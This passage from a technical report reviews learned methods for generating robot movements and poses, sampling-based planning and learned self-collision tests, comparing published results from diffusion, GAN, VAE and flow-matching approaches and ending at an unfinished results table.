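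Unlike independent noise, blending preserves linear relations between joints. If two angles add up to a constant in every nearby example, they add up to the same constant in any weighted average of those examples. But an average can still cause a collision when the examples pass an obstacle on different sides.

The table compares this method with replaying the nearest stored action and with a trained diffusion policy. The Push-T score is the share of the target area that a pushed block ends up covering, and the other scores are success rates in simulated manipulation tasks.

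| Task | Closed-form policy, no training | Nearest stored action | Trained diffusion policy (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Square | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Transport | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Can | 0.29 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

Preparing the untrained policy for Push-T took half a second, while training the neural version took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The untrained policy matches the trained one on Push-T, comes fairly close on Square and falls far behind on Can and Tool-Hang. Mishra and Manchester suspect that Can is difficult because the can starts in a much wider range of positions, which leaves fewer examples near any one of them.

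The scores measure whether the robot completed the task and don't count unwanted contact. A test on a real arm suggests why this matters. The policy, trained only on simulated demonstrations, returned the block to its target in 72 per cent of 25 episodes. Some of the failures happened because it copied the demonstrations reasonably well and so pushed against walls that existed in the simulation but not in the laboratory.

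### Searching inside a learned space

Bayesian optimisation struggled on Baxter partly because it had to search all 15 dimensions, and moving along most of them leads away from good throws. One remedy is to train a generator first and then search only over its inputs. Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues (2022) present a version called GenRL in *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models*. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to shoot a hockey puck to a target or throw a ball into a basket.

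A hockey shot in this system is a list of 483 numbers, seven joint commands at each of 69 time steps. The generator produces the whole list from two, three or six numbers, known as latent variables. Some of the generators were GANs, and the others were variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which one network compresses each recorded movement to a few numbers and another learns to reconstruct the movement from them. A separate policy receives the target's position and chooses the latent variables. It learns by reinforcement, trying shots and favouring choices that earn a higher reward. The reward is the negative of the distance by which the shot misses.

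The researchers produced the 40,000 training movements by guiding the arm through a few demonstrations and then adding random values to some of the joint velocities. Nearly all of GenRL's variety therefore came from noise, as it does with KDE, but here people chose which joints to disturb and added the noise once, before training.

Ghadirzadeh and colleagues compared GenRL with PPO and SAC, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that choose a new action at every time step and explore by choosing partly at random. Both were pre-trained on the same movements as GenRL, along with states and rewards that GenRL did not use. Neither learned to solve the hockey or the basketball task. In basketball, their shaky movements made the robot lose the ball at the start of the episode. GenRL's best hockey policy missed by about 3 cm on average and its best basketball policy by about 8 cm, although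 with the least suitable generator GenRL missed by 1.3 m in basketball.

They also measured safety on the hockey task by counting the time steps in which the blade touched the table. Contact was frequent with PPO and SAC. With GenRL, the blade never touched the table throughout training, and the collision tracker recorded only contact between the blade and the puck. This is better evidence than the Baxter comparison that a learned space can make trial and error safer, because it covers an entire search that was free to follow the reward.

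The comparison with PPO and SAC doesn't show how much of GenRL's benefit came from learning which movements are valid. PPO and SAC add fresh randomness at every step, so their movements are jerky, while every movement GenRL generates is a smooth, complete swing. A blade that travels just above a table will hit it if the arm shakes, whatever the policy has learned. Adding a small random change to whole recorded swings would have been a useful control, since it would have kept the movements smooth without the generator.

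The search can still reach bad outputs in principle. A VAE with two latent variables is trained mostly on latent values within about three units of zero, where 99 per cent of draws from its standard normal distribution fall. If the policy outputs a value of ten, the generator will still return 483 numbers, but its training gives no reason to expect them to form a sensible swing. GenRL's objective limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but it has no term that keeps the policy near the values used in training, so many small updates could carry it well outside them. A simple bound on the latent variables would prevent this, but a generator can still produce invalid samples inside its normal range.

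Choosing the generator that leads to the highest reward may not give the safest one. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues measured each generator's precision, the share of its samples that closely resemble a training movement, and its recall, the share of training movements that it can roughly reproduce. Across 18 generators for the hockey task, the policy's final reward correlated with recall (0.74) but hardly at all with precision (−0.07). For basketball, the correlations were 0.91 for recall and 0.43 for precision. Reward evidently depends more on covering the useful movements than on excluding odd ones, because the policy can learn to avoid a bad region of the latent space, though only after trying bad movements from it.

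### Learning a space of whole controllers

In *Policy Manifold Search*, Rakicevic, Cully and Kormushev (2021) applied the idea to much larger controllers, which are neural networks that respond to sensor readings. The controller for a simulated two-legged walker has about 2,000 weights. An evolutionary search collects controllers that behave differently from one another, and an autoencoder learns to compress their weights. The search then makes small changes to the compressed versions and expands them into new controllers. The cycle repeats, with the autoencoder retrained on the growing collection.

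The search aimed for variety, measured by how many of a fixed set of possible behaviours it found. Over five runs, the median number found was 15 per cent higher than the next best method's for the walker, and 9 per cent higher for a version where the walker kicks a ball. The method showed no gain on two tasks that involved striking a puck or ball. Rakicevic, Cully and Kormushev (2020) had tested an earlier version on three tasks in *Policy Manifold Search for Improving Diversity-based Neuroevolution* and found an advantage of up to 5 per cent.

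The gains depended on controlling the size of the changes. A small step in the compressed space can cause a huge change in the weights, because the decoder stretches some directions far more than others. Rakicevic and colleagues used the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of its local slopes, to adjust the noise. Without this adjustment, the search did little better than random sampling, so staying in a learned space was not enough to produce useful controllers.

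The published formula oddly sets the covariance of the compressed noise to σJᵀJ. If the decoder has a slope of 10 in one dimension, this makes the noise variance 100 times larger, but the stated goal of a fixed spread in the weights requires it to be 100 times smaller. The inverse, σ(JᵀJ)⁻¹, would give the correct scaling. Scaling the noise still made a large difference in the experiments, but the formula may not be the reason it worked.

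The search also deliberately leaves the learned space. When the autoencoder reconstructs a controller less accurately than average, the program adds noise to the original weights instead. This helps it discover behaviours that the autoencoder can't yet represent, and a fall in a simulator does no damage. On a real robot, the same step would mean running an almost arbitrary controller. None of the experiments measured unwanted collisions, so they support using learned spaces to find varied behaviour but provide little evidence about safety.

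### Why generative policies stay near their data

It matters whether a policy's outputs stay close to valid examples dependably or only as a side effect that could vanish in a new situation. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies mostly memorise, finding the training image most like the current one and recalling the actions that went with it. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy returned an action sequence from its training data.

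This would explain why such policies rarely produce bizarre movements. But a recalled movement was free of collisions in the scene and from the starting pose where it was recorded. If a cat is now nearby, the same smooth, familiar movement could hit it.

Memory alone doesn't explain good performance, though. In Mishra and Manchester's experiments, replaying the nearest stored action succeeded 14 per cent of the time on Square, against 89 per cent for the trained diffusion policy. Their nearest-action method compared measurements of the objects and the gripper, whereas the lookup table in He's work uses a trained image encoder to find the closest example. Training may mainly improve how well a policy matches the present situation to similar past ones.

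In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) used 28 benchmarks to investigate where generative policies' advantage comes from. They compared flow-matching policies with ordinary regression, which trains a network to predict a single action, using the same network architecture for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow matching was clearly ahead only on a few that required high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where it averaged 78 per cent success and regression averaged 58.

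Pan and colleagues found little sign that generative policies represent several different ways of doing a task. This ability is usually given as their advantage over regression, which averages the different ways into something useless. When they drew many actions for the same ambiguous situation, the actions formed a single cluster, and replacing a random draw with the average of 64 draws lowered success on Tool-Hang only from 80 to 76 per cent. These policies learn from far fewer examples relative to the size of their inputs, and apparently offer much less choice than the Baxter network, which was valuable because it offered many different throws at one target.

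The methods did differ in how they behaved in slightly unfamiliar situations. Pan and colleagues nudged the robot off its demonstrated paths and measured how far each predicted action lay from the space spanned by expert actions in neighbouring states. Flow matching stayed closer to that space than regression did, although the two had the same error on ordinary validation data. A simpler policy, trained with added noise and refining its answer only once, did about as well as flow matching. The benefit seems to come from correcting an action in several steps, each with its own training signal. In one Push-T example, a flow model that used more steps went round the block instead of straight into it.

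Pan and colleagues call this property manifold adherence, and say no known mechanism explains why generative policies should have more of it than regression policies. Without a known mechanism, nobody can say when it will fail, so it is hard to rely on for safety. Their measure also fails to detect some errors that matter for collisions. For example, the average of a path to the left of a post and a path to the right can hit the post, but it counts as perfect adherence because it lies in the space the two paths span.

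Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki (2026), in *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching*, build a constraint into the sampler that keeps samples close to the data manifold. Flow-matching training keeps the average error small, but a sample can still drift away from the data wherever the learned velocity points outwards. In their method, the network controls only movement along the manifold, and a fixed rule pulls the sample towards it, more strongly towards the end of generation. In the simplest form, the sample's distance from the manifold after a fraction t of the process is at most (1 − t) times the starting distance, however badly the network has learned. Success rose from 74 to 82 per cent on Push-T and from 60 to 72 per cent on Square.

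The manifold was known exactly for Square, where it is the set of valid rotations, but Nazerian and colleagues had to approximate it for Push-T by fitting a flat patch to the neighbours of each recorded action. These patches have no edges, so a sample can lie on one and still be far from any recorded action. The guarantee therefore suits thin constraint surfaces better than the thick regions that collision limits leave, because a sample can satisfy it and still be on the wrong side of a region's boundary.

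## Generating valid poses for the Panda arm and the Talos humanoid

A humanoid with both feet planted has to stay on a thin constraint surface of this kind. Lembono and colleagues trained GANs to generate poses close to such surfaces for two simulated robots, the seven-jointed Panda arm and the humanoid Talos. Unlike the throwing network, which produced whole movements, these networks produce single poses that a conventional planner joins into a path. The researchers left collisions out of the training, so the experiments show how well a network can learn a robot's other limits and how much that helps a planner that does its own collision checking.

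Both robots had to respect their joint limits. Panda also had to hold its gripper horizontal, which reduces its seven dimensions to five. A pose of Talos consists of 34 numbers: 28 joint angles and six numbers for the position and orientation of its body. Fixing both feet imposes 12 equations, which leaves 22 dimensions. Talos also had to balance, with its centre of mass above the area around its feet. Balance is an inequality, so it rules out some poses without reducing the number of dimensions.

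### Learning from examples and from formulas

The training set for each robot contained 25,000 poses, made by drawing random poses and projecting each one onto the constraint surface. The generator takes random noise and a target position for the hand. Its loss combines the usual GAN objective with penalties for missing the target, exceeding a joint limit and losing balance. For a joint at angle q with limits l and u, the excess is

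min(q − l, 0) + max(q − u, 0)

This is zero anywhere between the limits. A joint 0.1 rad above its upper limit has an excess of 0.1, which the penalty squares.

The target penalty is harder to evade than the landing-point term in the Baxter experiment because the training program calculates the hand's position from the generated joint angles rather than having the network predict it. The discriminator also receives the calculated position, which helps it recognise bad poses. Training took less than 15 minutes.

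The penalties can't replace the discriminator. When Lembono and colleagues trained the generator on the penalties alone, it produced nearly the same pose every time for a given target. One good pose is enough to bring all the penalties to zero, so minimizing them doesn't push the generator to find others. The discriminator adds that pressure because it is trained on the varied poses in the training set.

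### Repairing each sample

The generated poses are only close to the constraint surface, so the program repairs them by projection. Each step replaces the pose q with

q − αJ⁺r

where r lists the amounts by which q misses its constraints, and J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, the matrix of slopes that describes how r changes with q. If the constraints were linear, J⁺r would be the smallest change that cancels the errors, or comes as close as possible. The factor α sets how much of that change to apply.

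Lembono and colleagues compared 500 projections from uniformly random poses with 500 from GAN samples. On Talos, the GAN samples raised the success rate from 84.4 to 100 per cent and cut the average time from 20.5 to 2.1 ms. About half of the time saved came from avoiding failures. Successful projections from random poses took 10.5 ms on average, which implies that each failure ran for about 75 ms. They also needed nearly nine correction steps, compared with about two for the GAN samples. Projection was easier on Panda, where the GAN samples raised the success rate only from 98.6 to 100 per cent but cut the average time from 4.2 to 1.0 ms.

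The GAN also helped with inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put the hand in a required place. The success rate rose from 82.6 to 100 per cent on Talos and from 76.4 to 88.6 per cent on Panda.

These success rates don't measure collisions. A balanced pose with a hand inside the robot's own thigh would count as a success, so the 100 per cent on Talos can't be compared with the 98.4 per cent of Baxter throws that were free of self-collision. Projection can also create a collision, because it moves the limbs without taking into account what is near them. The collision checker therefore has to test the repaired pose.

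### Missing part of the admissible set

The two-link arm from the start of the report can reach the point (1, 1) in two ways. With θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ = 90°, the elbow is at (1, 0). With θ₁ = 90° and θ₂ = −90°, it is at (0, 1). A generator that averages the two produces θ₁ = 45° and θ₂ = 0°, which straightens the arm and puts the tip 59 cm past the target. This sample is outside the admissible set, and a simple test will reject it.

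A generator that has learned only the first pose makes a different kind of error, called mode collapse. Every sample reaches the target, so no test of the samples will reveal the fault. But if somebody puts a box at (1, 0), every sample hits it, and drawing more samples doesn't help. The robot then has no way to reach the target, although the second pose is still free.

Lembono and colleagues showed the problem on a two-link arm surrounded by round obstacles. A GAN with a single generator network covered only part of the collision-free region of joint space, while one with five networks covered most of it. For Panda and Talos they used ten networks, the number that performed best in planning. Each network trains as a separate generator and may produce a different group of poses. The sampler picks one of the ten outputs at random.

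An ensemble works well if each network is about equally likely to converge on any of the groups. With two such groups, ten independently trained networks have about a 0.2 per cent chance of all converging on the same one. But a group that only one network in twenty converges on would be missing from 60 per cent of ten-network ensembles.

### Planning with learned and uniform samples

The planner was a version of the rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, which grows a branching set of paths from the starting pose. It draws a random pose, finds the nearest pose in the tree, and moves from there towards the new one in small steps. After each step it projects the pose onto the constraint surface and checks it for collisions. If the projection fails or the pose is in collision, the planner stops extending that branch. It then tries to extend the tree to one of ten goal poses.

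Panda had to move its gripper from above a table to a shelf. Talos had to reach under a table in three environments of increasing difficulty. The results table gives the average planning time over 100 runs of each task, with the average number of attempts to extend the tree in brackets.

| Task | Uniform samples | GAN samples | 80% GAN, 20% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 1.44 s (117) | 0.74 s (60) | 0.90 s (68) |
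| Talos, task 1 | 1.20 s (16) | 0.28 s (10) | 0.43 s (14) |
| Talos, task 2 | 0.92 s (14) | 0.60 s (37) | 0.66 s (26) |
| Talos, task 3 | 3.94 s (99) | 1.05 s (52) | 1.11 s (41) |

GAN sampling was fastest on every task, mainly because its samples needed less projection. On the second Talos task, however, it needed more than twice as many extensions as uniform sampling, which suggests that it rarely produced the poses that task required. It also solved only 99 per cent of the Panda runs, while uniform sampling and the mixture solved all of them. One failure in a hundred is too few to establish a difference, but a sampler that misses some valid poses would be expected to fail in this way.

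The planner's checker did all the collision avoidance in these runs, so Lembono and colleagues could use the same Talos network in all three environments without retraining it. They point out that the network should also work among moving obstacles.

### Why uniform samples restore completeness

A planner is probabilistically complete if, whenever a path exists, its chance of finding one approaches 100 per cent as it draws more samples. Uniform sampling normally guarantees this because it eventually reaches every region that has volume. For thin constraint surfaces, Berenson and Srinivasa (2010) proved in *Probabilistically Complete Planning with End-Effector Pose Constraints* that projecting samples onto the surface preserves the guarantee for a class of RRT planners, given a suitable projection method.

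Suppose a path has to pass through some small region of the surface, and a fraction v of uniform samples project into it. A collapsed GAN might never produce a pose there. If one sample in five is uniform, the chance that n samples all miss the region is at most

(1 − 0.2v)ⁿ

This probability shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, however bad the GAN is. With v at 1 per cent, it is 13.5 per cent after 1,000 samples and 0.25 per cent after 3,000. A path usually needs samples in several such regions, and the same argument applies to each. In the worst case the GAN contributes nothing, and the planner needs about five times as many samples as it would with uniform sampling alone.

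Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2017), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, used the same argument for a sampler that learned from earlier motion plans. But on a simulated spacecraft task, planners that took 75 per cent or more of their samples from the network still failed on a few problems as the number of samples grew, because the network had missed important regions. The guarantee covers only what happens eventually, and a robot may run out of time first. Ichter and colleagues settled on taking half their samples from the network.

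As long as a checker tests every path, a gap in coverage mainly makes the generator less useful. The planner finds no path, and the robot stays where it is. A pose outside the admissible set is dangerous only if the robot uses it unchecked.

### Accuracy against coverage

Acar and Tee compared a GAN with a VAE on a robot that had to keep its hand at a fixed height and orientation. They discarded any sample that missed the required pose by more than 1 cm or 0.01 rad, rather than projecting it. Only 3.5 per cent of the VAE's samples passed, against 9 per cent of the GAN's. Such low rates are acceptable because sampling is fast. The VAE generated 1,000 poses in 12 ms, of which about 35 would be usable.

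The VAE was less accurate than the GAN but was the better sampler for planning, because its poses covered the constraint surface more evenly. In a maze, the planner solved 99 of 100 runs with the VAE, in an average of 19 seconds, and 89 with the GAN, in an average of 94 seconds. When the robot carried a tray with both arms, the same planner solved 99 per cent of runs with the VAE and 61 per cent with the GAN. Three other planners also did better with the VAE. Acar and Tee attribute the GAN's results on the tray task to mode collapse. They used a single generator, so their comparison doesn't show how a VAE would compare with an ensemble like Lembono and colleagues'.

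They also tested a planner that drew from a fixed store of the 10,000 poses used in training. It was the fastest method on an easy task with two walls, where it solved 97.6 per cent of runs, but it solved only 37 per cent in the maze. Obstacles may rule out the few stored poses that a narrow passage requires.

A planner that projected uniform samples found no way through the maze within the 200-second limit. Newer software has made projection much faster without learning. In *Vectorizing Projection in Manifold-Constrained Motion Planning for Real-Time Whole-Body Control*, Iyer, Chang and colleagues (2026) project several poses at once on one processor core. In a different maze, their planner took 0.03 seconds on average with a Panda arm, compared with 25 seconds for a standard projection planner on the same computer. It also took 0.005 to 0.016 seconds on average to plan for Digit, a humanoid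 that had to carry a box while keeping its balance and both feet fixed.

Lembono and colleagues' best average for Talos was 280 ms. The robots, tasks and processors differ, so comparing these times doesn't show how much learning helps. But Lembono and colleagues offered their GAN mainly as a way to save planning time, and that argument is weaker now that projection alone can be this fast.

### All the poses that keep the hand in place

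Generators may still be useful for finding many alternative poses. A seven-jointed arm can usually move its elbow while its hand stays still. A connected set of these poses is called a self-motion manifold, and a single hand position may have several separate ones. In *Approximating High Dimensional Self-Motion Manifolds via Deep Generative Models*, Gao, Song and Wu (2026) trained a flow-matching model to sample these sets for a seven-jointed KUKA arm. Fixing the hand's position and orientation takes six equations, so each set is a one-dimensional curve. Fixing only the position takes three equations and leaves a four-dimensional set, which earlier curve-tracing methods can't handle.

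For the curves, the raw samples had an average error of 1.39 per cent, which combines a position error of about 1 per cent of the arm's maximum reach with an orientation error of about 3°. Three correction steps, similar to Lembono and colleagues' projection, reduced the error to 1.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent and increased the computing time from only 297 to 375 ms. An older learned method, which describes each curve with a Fourier series, started with an error of 33.5 per cent and still had 7 per cent after the same corrections, so projection evidently needs a good starting point. For the four-dimensional sets, correction reduced the average position error from 0.048 to 0.0013 per cent of the maximum reach.

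These figures measure how close the samples lie to the manifold, and a generator that had collapsed to a few poses could score just as well. Gao and colleagues' plots suggest good coverage of the curves, but a four-dimensional set can't be plotted in the same way. They did not report a collision test. The training poses respect the joint limits, so the samples should tend to respect them too, but the correction formula has no term for the limits and could push a joint beyond its range.

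### Training on collision-free poses

Zhang and Jiao (2025), in *IKDiffuser*, also removed self-colliding poses from their data, then trained a diffusion model on 10 million of the remaining poses. They generated 100 poses for each of 5,000 hand targets, and 0.49 per cent self-collided for a single Franka arm, 1.78 per cent for Baxter's two arms and 8.18 per cent for a mobile robot with two arms. The Baxter figure is close to the throwing network's 1.6 per cent, although a throw must stay clear along its whole path and these are single poses. Training on hundreds of times more examples did not eliminate self-collisions.

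Zhang, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2026), in *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow*, used a separate checker with detailed robot geometry to confirm that the training poses for their flow-matching model, GenGenIK, were valid. Even so, 0.52 per cent of its samples for a Franka arm and 1.97 per cent for the G1 humanoid self-collided. GenGenIK handles joint limits more reliably because a fixed function maps every output into the allowed range.

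GenGenIK can also take a point cloud of the room as input. In 1,024 grasping problems in unfamiliar rooms, 84.7 per cent of its poses were clear of the surroundings. That fell to 17.6 per cent without the point cloud and 22.7 per cent with a cloud from the wrong room, so the network was clearly using the scene. Even with the correct cloud, about one pose in seven hit something.

Drawing several poses and checking each one helps, but less than the success rate of a single draw suggests. A single draw met all the requirements 80.9 per cent of the time. If draws failed independently, all eight draws for a problem would fail about twice in a million problems. In the experiment, all eight failed in 1.8 per cent of problems, so the failures must cluster in particular scenes. A robot in one of those scenes could keep drawing bad poses even though the average success rate is high.

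Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on kinds of task that were not in its training data. With 32 draws per problem, it solved 97.3 per cent of pushing tasks without having trained on any. When they left tasks that involve reaching under a table out of the training data, the model solved none of them, while a model trained on them solved 93.3 per cent.

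## Learned self-collision tests for robot arms and humanoid bodies

IKDiffuser and GenGenIK learned from valid poses alone, and roughly 0.5 to 8 per cent of their samples still self-collided. Engineers can instead train a network on both valid and colliding poses, so that it learns the boundary between them directly. This network tests poses rather than generating them, and it can be applied to a pose from any source.

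### Learning the boundary

To build such a test, a program draws random poses and uses a geometric collision checker to label each one as free or colliding. A network then learns a function g(q) that is positive when the pose q is free and negative when it is colliding. The same function works in any room as long as the gripper is empty.

A geometric checker already gives a yes or no. The learned function adds a direction, because its gradient ∇g, the list of its slopes with respect to each joint angle, points towards the change of pose that raises g fastest. The step

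q ← q + (m − g) ∇g / ‖∇g‖²

brings g up to a chosen level m, provided that g is roughly linear nearby. It works like the projection that Lembono and colleagues used on Talos, but for an inequality.

On the two-link arm, the gripper comes too close to the shoulder mount when the elbow bends more than 168.5° in either direction, so the ideal function is g = 168.5° − |θ₂|. At an elbow angle of 175°, g is −6.5° and its slope with respect to θ₂ is −1. With m = 0, the step therefore unbends the elbow by 6.5° and puts the arm on the boundary. The slope with respect to θ₁ is zero, so the shoulder does not move.

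A trained network misclassifies some poses. Labelling a free pose as colliding wastes a sample or causes a detour, but labelling a colliding pose as free is more serious because the robot may hit itself. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. On the two-link arm, only 6.4 per cent of elbow angles are forbidden, so a function that classified every pose as free would be 93.6 per cent accurate and miss every collision.

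The usual protection is to accept a pose only if g exceeds some positive margin m. Many errors occur close to the boundary, where a small mistake in g can change its sign, and the margin catches those. It also rejects some valid poses. On the two-link arm, a margin of 3° raises the share of poses rejected from 6.4 to 8.0 per cent, which hardly matters, but a humanoid that has to clasp its hands can't keep any distance between them.

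Learned tests began as fast substitutes for geometric checkers. *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists among earlier methods D-Fastron, which groups configurations into clusters and trains a small classifier for each. N-Penetrate (2022) used a neural classifier to correct colliding meshes, and added training examples near the collision boundary as it learned. More recent methods try to learn how far a pose is from the nearest collision as well as whether it collides.

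### A distance measured in joint angles

Long and colleagues measure that distance in radians of joint movement. If C is the set of all self-colliding configurations, the distance from a configuration q is

f(q) = min ‖q − q′‖, over all q′ in C

They then refine the definition, because whether two links touch depends only on the joints between them. Each stored collision therefore comes with the range of joints, a to b, that caused it, and the distance counts only those:

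f(q) = min ‖q_a:b − q′_a:b‖, over all q′ in C

If links 3 and 5 collide, for example, the calculation uses joints 3 to 5.

The two definitions would agree if the list of collisions were complete. Two colliding links still collide when joints that aren't between them move, so a complete list would always include a version of the collision in which those joints match the current pose. A real training set is only a sample and may lack that version. Suppose the elbow of the two-link arm is at 90°, which is 78.5° from the forbidden strip, and the nearest stored collision has a shoulder angle 60° away from the current one. The first definition gives √(78.5² + 60²), or about 99°, which overestimates the distance by about 20°. The second gives the correct 78.5°. Long and colleagues call the first definition overly conservative, but in this case it makes the arm seem safer than it is.

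Including fewer joints also lets the same number of samples cover the possible joint positions more densely. With ten values per joint, six joints have a million combinations, while three have only a thousand.

The distance is zero everywhere inside the forbidden region. The published definition of the safe set includes every pose whose distance is at least zero, so taken literally it includes the colliding poses too. The arm is protected only while the distance stays above zero. The exact function also has no slope inside the region, so it can keep an arm from entering a collision but can't guide it out of one.

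Long and colleagues generated the training data for a six-jointed xArm6 by testing random configurations in a physics simulator. On 10,000 new configurations, the network's estimate was wrong by 0.029 rad (1.7°) on average. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.054 rad, nearly twice the average error. For normally distributed errors, the ratio would be about 1.25, so a minority of estimates must be much worse than the rest. Some errors must exceed the planner's safety margin of 0.05 rad, but the published figures don't show how many of those were overestimates or how many occurred close to a collision.

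### From the distance to a moving arm

A second network estimates the distance to obstacles, which a depth camera records as a cloud of points. The smaller of the two distances is the barrier value h. A value of 0.5 rad means that every configuration within 0.5 rad is free, so the planner can clear a ball of joint space with a single query. The planner subtracts the margin from each ball's radius, links overlapping balls into a chain, and fits a smooth curve inside them.

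In 20 trials with the real arm, this method took 0.22 seconds on average, against 0.96 to 1.05 seconds for four standard planners. It needed 635 collision checks, while the others needed at least 4,766. The paths were about the same length. The standard planners also used learned distance functions, so the comparison measures speed and gives little evidence about accuracy. If the network overestimates a distance, the ball includes colliding poses and the planner accepts them all at once.

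While the arm moves, a controller uses the same value h as a control barrier function. It chooses the joint velocity u closest to the one that would follow the plan, subject to

∇h · u + ∂h/∂t + h ≥ 0

The middle term accounts for moving obstacles. If nothing in the room moves and the arm is 0.2 rad from a collision, it can approach at no more than 0.2 rad per second. At 0.1 rad the limit falls to 0.1 rad per second, so the arm slows down as it gets closer.

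Because h is only an estimate, Long and colleagues also built a more conservative controller. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. It then requires the condition to hold with 90 per cent probability, even if the errors are somewhat worse than the spread indicates. As they describe the procedure, the repeated runs use the obstacle network, so this method may not account for errors in the self-collision distance.

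In 50 simulated trials with an arm beside a shelf, an ordinary controller that only followed the planned path reached the goal safely 68 per cent of the time, although nothing in the scene moved and the planner had judged every path collision-free. The basic barrier raised this to 88 per cent and the cautious one to 100. With three moving obstacles, the rates were 18, 70 and 100 per cent. Fifty successes out of fifty are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

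The cautious controller was safer, but with moving obstacles it strayed about ten times as far from the planned path as the ordinary controller did. This deviation is harmless if the task is to reach a point in free space, but it could spoil a task that depends on the path itself, such as wiping a surface.

For the real arm, Long and colleagues report figures only for planning, along with photographs of the arm moving out of the way of approaching objects. They don't count self-collisions separately from collisions with obstacles in any of their robot tests, so although the self-collision function ran as part of a working system, its own contribution to safety is unmeasured.

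### Moving a body out of collision

Motion for humanoids often starts as motion of a digital human, because large collections of recorded human movement are available to learn from. The most common body model, SMPL, turns a list of joint rotations and a description of body shape into a mesh, a surface made of triangles, but it doesn't prevent this surface from passing through itself. A generated movement can look natural while one forearm passes through the other, and even poses reconstructed from images of real people sometimes self-intersect.

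Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PoseShield*, trained a function to correct such poses. Unlike the arm's distance function, theirs has to work from inside the forbidden region, so it takes negative values there. Given a colliding pose θ₀, their program looks for the pose θ that

minimises the distance from θ to θ₀, subject to g(θ) ≥ m

They built a dataset of about 931,000 poses by adding random noise to existing motion data, and used 90 per cent of it to train g. They labelled the poses with an exact collision test on the mesh, which ignored overlaps between neighbouring patches of skin, as in the armpit or behind the knee, much as a robot's collision checker skips neighbouring links. About 57 per cent of the poses in the dataset self-collided.

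An ordinary classifier is a poor choice for g because its output flattens out. Suppose it computes a score s and converts it to a probability of being free, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = −10, the probability and its slope are both about 0.000045. A solver that extrapolates linearly from this slope would calculate that s has to rise by about 11,000 to reach a probability of one half, when a rise of 10 is enough. A slope of exactly zero gives the solver no direction to move in.

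Li and colleagues therefore train g to have a slope of 1 everywhere, a condition known as the Eikonal equation. Distances have this property, since moving one unit straight away from a boundary increases the distance to it by one unit. In practice, training compares the values of g 0.01 ahead of and 0.01 behind each pose along the gradient, and penalises any difference other than 0.02. It also penalises g for having the wrong sign.

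PoseShield's success at correcting collisions depended almost entirely on the slope condition. The method removed every collision in 479 of 500 self-colliding test poses (95.8 per cent), but success fell to 6.8 per cent when the researchers left the condition out. A standard classifier used in the same way succeeded in 5.6 per cent of cases, although it distinguished free poses from colliding ones almost as accurately (93.1 per cent, against 93.9 for PoseShield). Accurate collision detection therefore does not ensure that a test can be used to correct collisions.

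Li and colleagues also prove that their solver converges if g always has the right sign and its slope never vanishes. No smooth function can meet the second condition everywhere. In the two-link arm, for example, g has to fall below zero and rise again as the elbow passes through the forbidden strip. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, where the arm is folded exactly shut and is equally far from both edges of the strip. Such points may be rare, since 95 per cent of the test poses had a slope within 10 per cent of 1, but the proof doesn't strictly apply to the trained network, so the measured success rate is a better guide than the proof.

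PoseShield also sometimes predicted the wrong sign, classifying 3.1 per cent of colliding poses as free. The overall accuracy and the mix of poses in the data imply that it classified about 10 per cent of free poses as colliding, so it errs towards caution. Even so, about 4 per cent of the poses it classified as free were colliding. An exact mesh test after the correction would catch these.

The corrections moved the body's surface by 5.9 cm on average. COAP, the most successful of the earlier methods tested, moved it by 10.6 cm and fully resolved the collisions in only 44.6 per cent of the poses. Raising the margin m removed more collisions but changed the poses more. The researchers kept the changes small partly by penalising rotations near the trunk more heavily than rotations near the hands, because turning a shoulder moves the whole arm.

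The success rate was lower on PROX, a set of poses reconstructed from images, where PoseShield resolved 80 per cent and COAP 56 per cent. Each correction took about seven seconds, too long for a robot that has to react while moving. The function also works for only one body shape, so a different body requires new training. This would matter less for a robot, whose shape is fixed, but Li and colleagues tested only human meshes.

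One method for whole movements kept the trained function and changed the random noise that a motion generator starts from until the resulting movement had fewer collisions. Editing the poses directly stayed closer to the original movement, by one measure, but left more overlap and caused more jitter and foot sliding. Changing the noise helps because the generator has learned how one pose normally follows another.

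### Searching the noise without gradients

*PhysibleMDM* (Stölzle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also changes a generator's starting noise, but without a learned collision function. The generator is a diffusion model trained on people walking in 100 styles, such as imitating a cat or pretending to push a lawn mower. It uses 78,840 random numbers for each 20-frame segment. Once these are all fixed, the model always produces the same movement, so searching for a better movement means searching for better random numbers.

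The search starts with 64 sets of random numbers and generates a movement from each. It scores the movements, shifts the centre of the search towards the best ones, adjusts how widely it samples around that centre, and repeats the process 100 times. The program keeps the first 15 frames (half a second) of the best movement and continues from there.

The search only compares scores, so the collision test needs no gradient. Stölzle and colleagues enclose each body part in a box and measure how far the boxes overlap. The boxes are usually larger than the parts inside them, which gives the test a rough margin. However, the test compares only left limbs with right limbs and never an arm with the trunk, so the search could separate two arms by pushing one into the chest without making the score worse.

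One experiment used a 150-frame lawn-mower sequence in which the arms passed through each other. The search, whose only objective was to reduce self-collision, made the overlap between the checked body parts negligible. The rendered frames still show a recognisable mowing movement, although the researchers didn't score the style of this sequence separately.

They did score it in a larger test across all 100 styles, in which the search also had to improve foot contact and follow a commanded path. They used a classifier to check whether the intended style of each movement was recognisable. The table's smoothness score is the negative logarithm of a measure of jerk, so values closer to zero mean smoother movement.

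| Method | Average overlap per pair (mm) | Style recognised | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
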